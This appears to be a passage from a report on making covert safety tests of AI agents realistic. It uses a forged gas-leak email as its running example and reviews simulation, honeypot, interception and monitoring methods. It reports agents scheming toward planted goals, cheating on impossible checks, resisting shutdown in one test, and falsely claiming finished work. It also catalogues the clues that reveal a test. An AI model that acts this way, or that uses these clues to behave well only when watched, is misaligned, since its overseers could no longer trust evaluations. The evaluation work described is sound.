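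OpenAI's researchers had another model make up the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 records of their colleagues' work with a coding agent, and gave the simulating model four aids:

- The original record, so that a repeated call gets its original answer.
- The code as it stood at the time, in a container where simple commands can really run.
- A database of past tool calls and their results.
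- Read-only access to network services.

A judge model then saw two endings to the same piece of work, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, where guessing would give 50%.

This is a strong result for a hard problem, but it has limits. The judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, so a different model might notice flaws that GPT-5.4 overlooks. The study also used only records for which the complete code was available. Code is unusually easy to restore because programmers keep its past versions, which nobody does for a contractor's workload or an engineer's whereabouts. Read-only access does not fully solve this problem, because a live service returns current data even when the test recreates a situation from last month.

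### Adding a test to recorded work

Replaying deployment data can only reproduce emergencies that actually happened. LURE, a method by Igor Ivanov and David Africa, removes this limit by replaying a record of real agent work and adding a test at the end. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, the resulting tests are almost as realistic as genuine conversations.

For the gas company, testers could take the record of a morning when the agent answered thirty ordinary emails and add the forged leak report as the thirty-first. The agent would then receive the report after handling real residents' questions and real work orders. The test uses no live systems, so testers can try a hundred versions of the report.

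A clue is most likely to appear where the invented message joins the real record. A report that mentions snow in a record from June reveals the test, and a report that is better written than the other thirty might too. The agent's calls after that point again need simulated answers. The leak itself may also look like a test, even if the record of the morning before it is genuine.

### Real software in an invented world

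An agent's usual software gives it instructions, tools and automatic reminders, and the agent may recognize a simulation if these are wrong. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore built DISH, which runs a model inside the actual software of a coding agent such as Claude Code, while a second model plays the user. According to the tool's documentation, Meridian Labs' *Dish*, testers can also build a real code repository into the container so that the simulating model doesn't have to invent files.

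The researchers used 12 coding scenarios and a reworded version of each. In sorting tests with DISH, the test seemed more realistic than the real work in 21% of pairs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up from 9% without it, and in 3% for GPT-5.5, up from 0.1%. Three other models gained one or two percentage points each, which could be chance. DISH did not make models mention their suspicions less often.

Combining DISH with repeated redrafting of the simulated user's messages worked better than either method alone for all five models. GPT-5.5 reached 9%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the average score for voiced suspicion fell from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the researchers recreated 50 real coding tasks, so that the subject matter could not reveal the test, neither method alone got Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 above 20%. Tests built on real software evidently still contain other clues, probably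 including the simulated user.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, took the simpler approach of giving the simulating model a library of real instructions, tool descriptions and code to copy from. The agent being tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to fix a program so that it passed a check that no fix could satisfy, and the user had forbidden it to change the check. With the library, a judge mistook the test for real work in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6% without it. The agent's rate of cheating did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about less realistic tests of that model.

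The judge's reasoning shows that it recognized tests because they looked too clean or had an unrealistic user, artificial pressure or contradictory tool results. Using real material reduced the first three problems but slightly increased the contradictions, probably because a more detailed environment is harder for the simulating model to keep track of.

The library hardly helped in a more dramatic scene, where the agent could prevent its own shutdown. With the original story, the judge almost never took the test for real. Rewriting the story raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it to 19.3%. The gas company should therefore write a believable leak report first and then copy the layout of its inbox.

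Using real software also brings back some danger, because the agent's commands actually run. They stay harmless only if the container has no route to the outside, and Anthropic's testers wrongly believed their setup had none.

### Tests planted in real work

*AutoHoney* places honeypots in the codebases of four production systems. A honeypot is a realistic opportunity for misconduct, such as a chance to weaken a monitoring system while tidying the code around it. The pipeline generates the honeypots automatically and evaluates how the models respond.

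The researchers gave the models goals that conflicted with their task, through instructions, planted documentation or hints in the code. Having a goal mattered more than which goal it was, and models schemed substantially even to "promote mechanical pencils". A more serious threat to the goal and a broader task also predicted more scheming, while urgency had little effect. Recognising the test usually made models behave better, although some still schemed. These results show what can lead a model to misbehave, but they cannot show how often an ordinary agent would, because it has no such goal in its instructions.

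The abstract describes the codebases as real but does not specify what contained the agents' changes. An agent can edit a copy of a production codebase without affecting the running service, and changes normally reach users only after somebody approves and installs them. That barrier is strong if the agent lacks permission to approve its own work, but weaker for planted documentation, which a human colleague or another agent might read and believe.

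Published accounts of covert tests in live traffic seem to be rare. GAO and CCDH tested live products, but from outside, and the chatbots could not act on what they read. No provider or operator appears to have published results from planting a false emergency in the work of an agent that could take real action in response. Companies may run such tests without publishing them, since a detailed description could help attackers and would make the tests easier for later models to recognise. Available guidance, such as AWS's, mostly discourages covert tests in live traffic.

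### Catching the agent's actions

Tool interception lets a test use the real inbox and its live data without most of the live effects. Software between the agent and its tools checks each call and either passes it on or returns a simulated result.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system that makes an agent's reversible changes in a shadow copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox until the system has checked the whole task. An unprotected agent caused a forbidden effect in all 45 of the paper's risky tasks. Defences modelled on existing ones stopped 14 of these effects in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. A tester can use the same design but never release the messages in the outbox.

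For the forged gas leak, the rules might look like this:

| Agent's call | What the software does | Possible clue |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the rota, maps or procedures | Passes the call to the real system, read-only | Real data contradict the story |
| Looks up the resident | Adds an invented account to the real results | The account has no past bills |
| Opens or changes a work order | Saves it in a temporary layer that later lookups also read | The contractor never reacts to it |
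| Pages the engineer | Catches the page and returns a simulated acknowledgement | The engineer always answers after exactly a minute |
| Sends an email | Catches it and confirms that it went out | Nobody replies and no message ever bounces |
| Saves a note to memory | Writes to a temporary copy | The copy is out of date |
| Makes any other call | Blocks it and returns an ordinary error | The error occurs only in tests |

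Letting the agent read real data makes the scene convincing but also easy to disprove. If the building has a gas sensor the agent can check, the sensor will show clean air. The testers then have to simulate that reading too, or choose a building without a sensor.

Testers can't reliably tell from a tool's name which row of the table it belongs in. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file it reads. Their system, CAPER, runs each command in an isolated copy and examines what changed before approving it. When harm was hidden inside a tool, it occurred in 7.8% of tasks with CAPER and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. At the gas company, viewing a work order in the contractor's system might similarly mark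 it as seen and notify somebody. Testers should therefore run every call in a copy first and watch what it does.

### Why the rest must be blocked

No list of calls will be complete, so the software should block any call that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's instructions before the false Philadelphia tip show the danger of allowing whatever a list does not forbid. Blocking by default limits the damage from an incomplete list to a spoiled test. CAPER applies this rule by switching off the network, because a rollback cannot recall a message that has left the container. It still records each attempted connection, its destination and the files the program had read beforehand.

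A plain "service unavailable" is a better reply to a blocked call than "blocked during test", which would immediately reveal the test to the agent. This only works if the real services sometimes fail in the same way. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) makes the related point that a faithful simulator has to reproduce timeouts, missing files and refused permissions instead of inventing a success every time. An agent might suspect a test if its tools worked more smoothly than usual.

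Blocking unlisted calls can also distort the results. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent pages the engineer correctly in 80, mishandles the report in 5, and tries an unlisted call in 15, which the testers then stop. If they discard those 15 runs, the failure rate is 5 in 85, or about 6%, but it would be 20% if all 15 would have ended badly. The discarded runs may matter most because the agent did something unexpected in them. The testers should report them separately and read each one to find out what the agent was trying to do.

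### Keeping the false world consistent

Once the agent has opened a work order, every later lookup has to show it. If a simulated engineer acknowledges the page at 10:02, the rota has to show that engineer as busy at 10:05. If the testers forget to update the vehicle map, it will show the engineer's van still parked at the depot. One such mistake can reveal the test, or give the agent good reason to page a second engineer, which the testers then count as a fault.

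*State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at PayPal that keeps one central record of the simulated world. The record contains only facts that were there at the start or that an authorised tool call created, and every simulated reply has to agree with it. The designers report a score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool calls and results. This evidence is indirect because a language model gave the score and was judging the agent more than the simulator.

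A language model also updates PayPal's record, and models are surprisingly bad at this. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the complete state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked what would change. The models were right at least 99% of the time when nothing changed, but only 10% to 23% of the time when something did. For calls that changed five or more items, the reported rates for six of the models were about 3% to 12%. Opening a work order could easily change that many items, including the order list, the crew's schedule and the customer's history.

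Four of the models still gave the agent a correct reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where a call changed at least three items and the model got the new state wrong. A tester who read only the replies would miss these errors until a later lookup returned the wrong answer. The models did not use extended reasoning, and newer ones may do better, but the gas company should still let ordinary program code keep the record and use a language model only for free text, such as the contractor's reply.

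The simulated environment also needs to start with the right data. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared code-based copies of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with the originals, using 50 recorded interactions. Before each comparison, the researchers recreated the real system's exact state, because a copy could otherwise fail just for lacking a user the agent expected to find. In the gas company's simulation, the caretaker named in an old email must also appear in the address book.

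### Separating the test from real mail

Real mail keeps arriving during a test. If one agent handles both the real mail and the test mail, the software has to identify which of the agent's actions stem from the false report. Cordon tracks which earlier results an agent used to produce each new one, which helps as long as the agent keeps real and false reports separate. But the agent might put the false leak and a real one into the same message to the duty engineer. Holding that message to stop the false report would also delay the response to the real leak.

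It seems safer to test a copy of the agent. The testers copy its memory and inbox, add a forged email only to the copy, and let the original keep handling the real mail. The copy can read current data, but interception software catches everything it tries to change or send. The copy also needs its own login details, as AWS recommends, with no write access to live systems, so that a bug in the interception software doesn't let it page a real engineer.

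This makes cleaning up much easier. The false leak never enters the live agent's memory, so nobody has to remove it from there, and the testers can delete the temporary layer in one step. Some traces will remain elsewhere. Lookups may leave entries in access logs or in a list of recently viewed accounts, and the provider may store the conversation. The testers also need their own record of the test, which they should keep where neither the agent nor any later version can search it.

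Each of these protections can produce a clue that the agent is being tested. A new login name may show up in the agent's own settings. If a copy is made on Friday and started on Monday, its clock will be days ahead of its latest mail. The testers can remove both clues by giving the copy a login name in the usual style and starting it within minutes of making it.

Interception also hides faults in whatever it replaces. If the password for the live pager account expired last week, an intercepted page will appear to succeed even though a real one would fail. The company can check that connection separately by sending a clearly labelled technical message through the live pager. The split also doesn't test the engineer, who never hears of the leak. To test the engineer, the company has to let the page through, which requires the control team and the other safeguards of a live exercise.

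### Watching real work instead

An operator could examine its agent's real work, as Zhang did with coding agents, instead of using false scenarios. The agent then has no test to recognise, though it may still suspect one.

| Method | What is real | Possible live effects | Rare emergencies on demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Everything | Those of ordinary work | No |
| Replay | The conversation up to the last reply | None | Only recorded ones |
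| LURE | The work before the added test | None, if the tools are simulated | Yes |
| DISH | The agent's software | Whatever escapes the container | Yes |
| Split agent with interception | Software and current data | Whatever the interception misses | Yes |
| Test planted in live work | Everything except the planted item | Anything the agent or the staff do | Yes |

Monitoring works well for faults that are fairly common. In OpenAI's production data, GPT-5.4 claimed to have finished work it had not done in 259 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, the gas company's agent would make about 130 such claims a year if it handled 50,000 messages. The company could find many of them automatically by comparing each claim with the pager's log or the list of work orders. This would measure the fault better than a handful of covert tests would, and it would cost less.

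Monitoring can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But it depends on the grader, and some misbehaviour leaves little evidence in the agent's visible output. OpenAI's graders read the model's private reasoning to judge whether the model had presented as true something its reasoning contradicted. A customer may see only a summary of that reasoning or none of it.

OpenAI's researchers point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. At 50,000 messages a year, the gas company would see one such failure every 200 years on average, and would learn of it only after the harm had begun.

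Serious leaks with misleading details pose the same problem. If one arrives every four years, a decade of perfect monitoring yields two or three examples. To show with 95% confidence that the agent mishandles fewer than 5% of them, the company would need 59 examples without a failure, which would take 236 years. By then the provider would have replaced the model many times. OpenAI's researchers suggest oversampling situations where failures are more likely and correcting for this in the calculation. This makes better use of existing records, but it cannot supply examples of a kind of emergency that the records do not contain.

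The logs are still the best source of material for tests of such emergencies. They show how frightened residents write, which details they leave out and how long engineers take to answer. They may also contain near misses. If the agent once booked a routine inspection for a faint smell that turned out to be a real leak, the testers can give every new model that report, then vary the wording, the time and the address.
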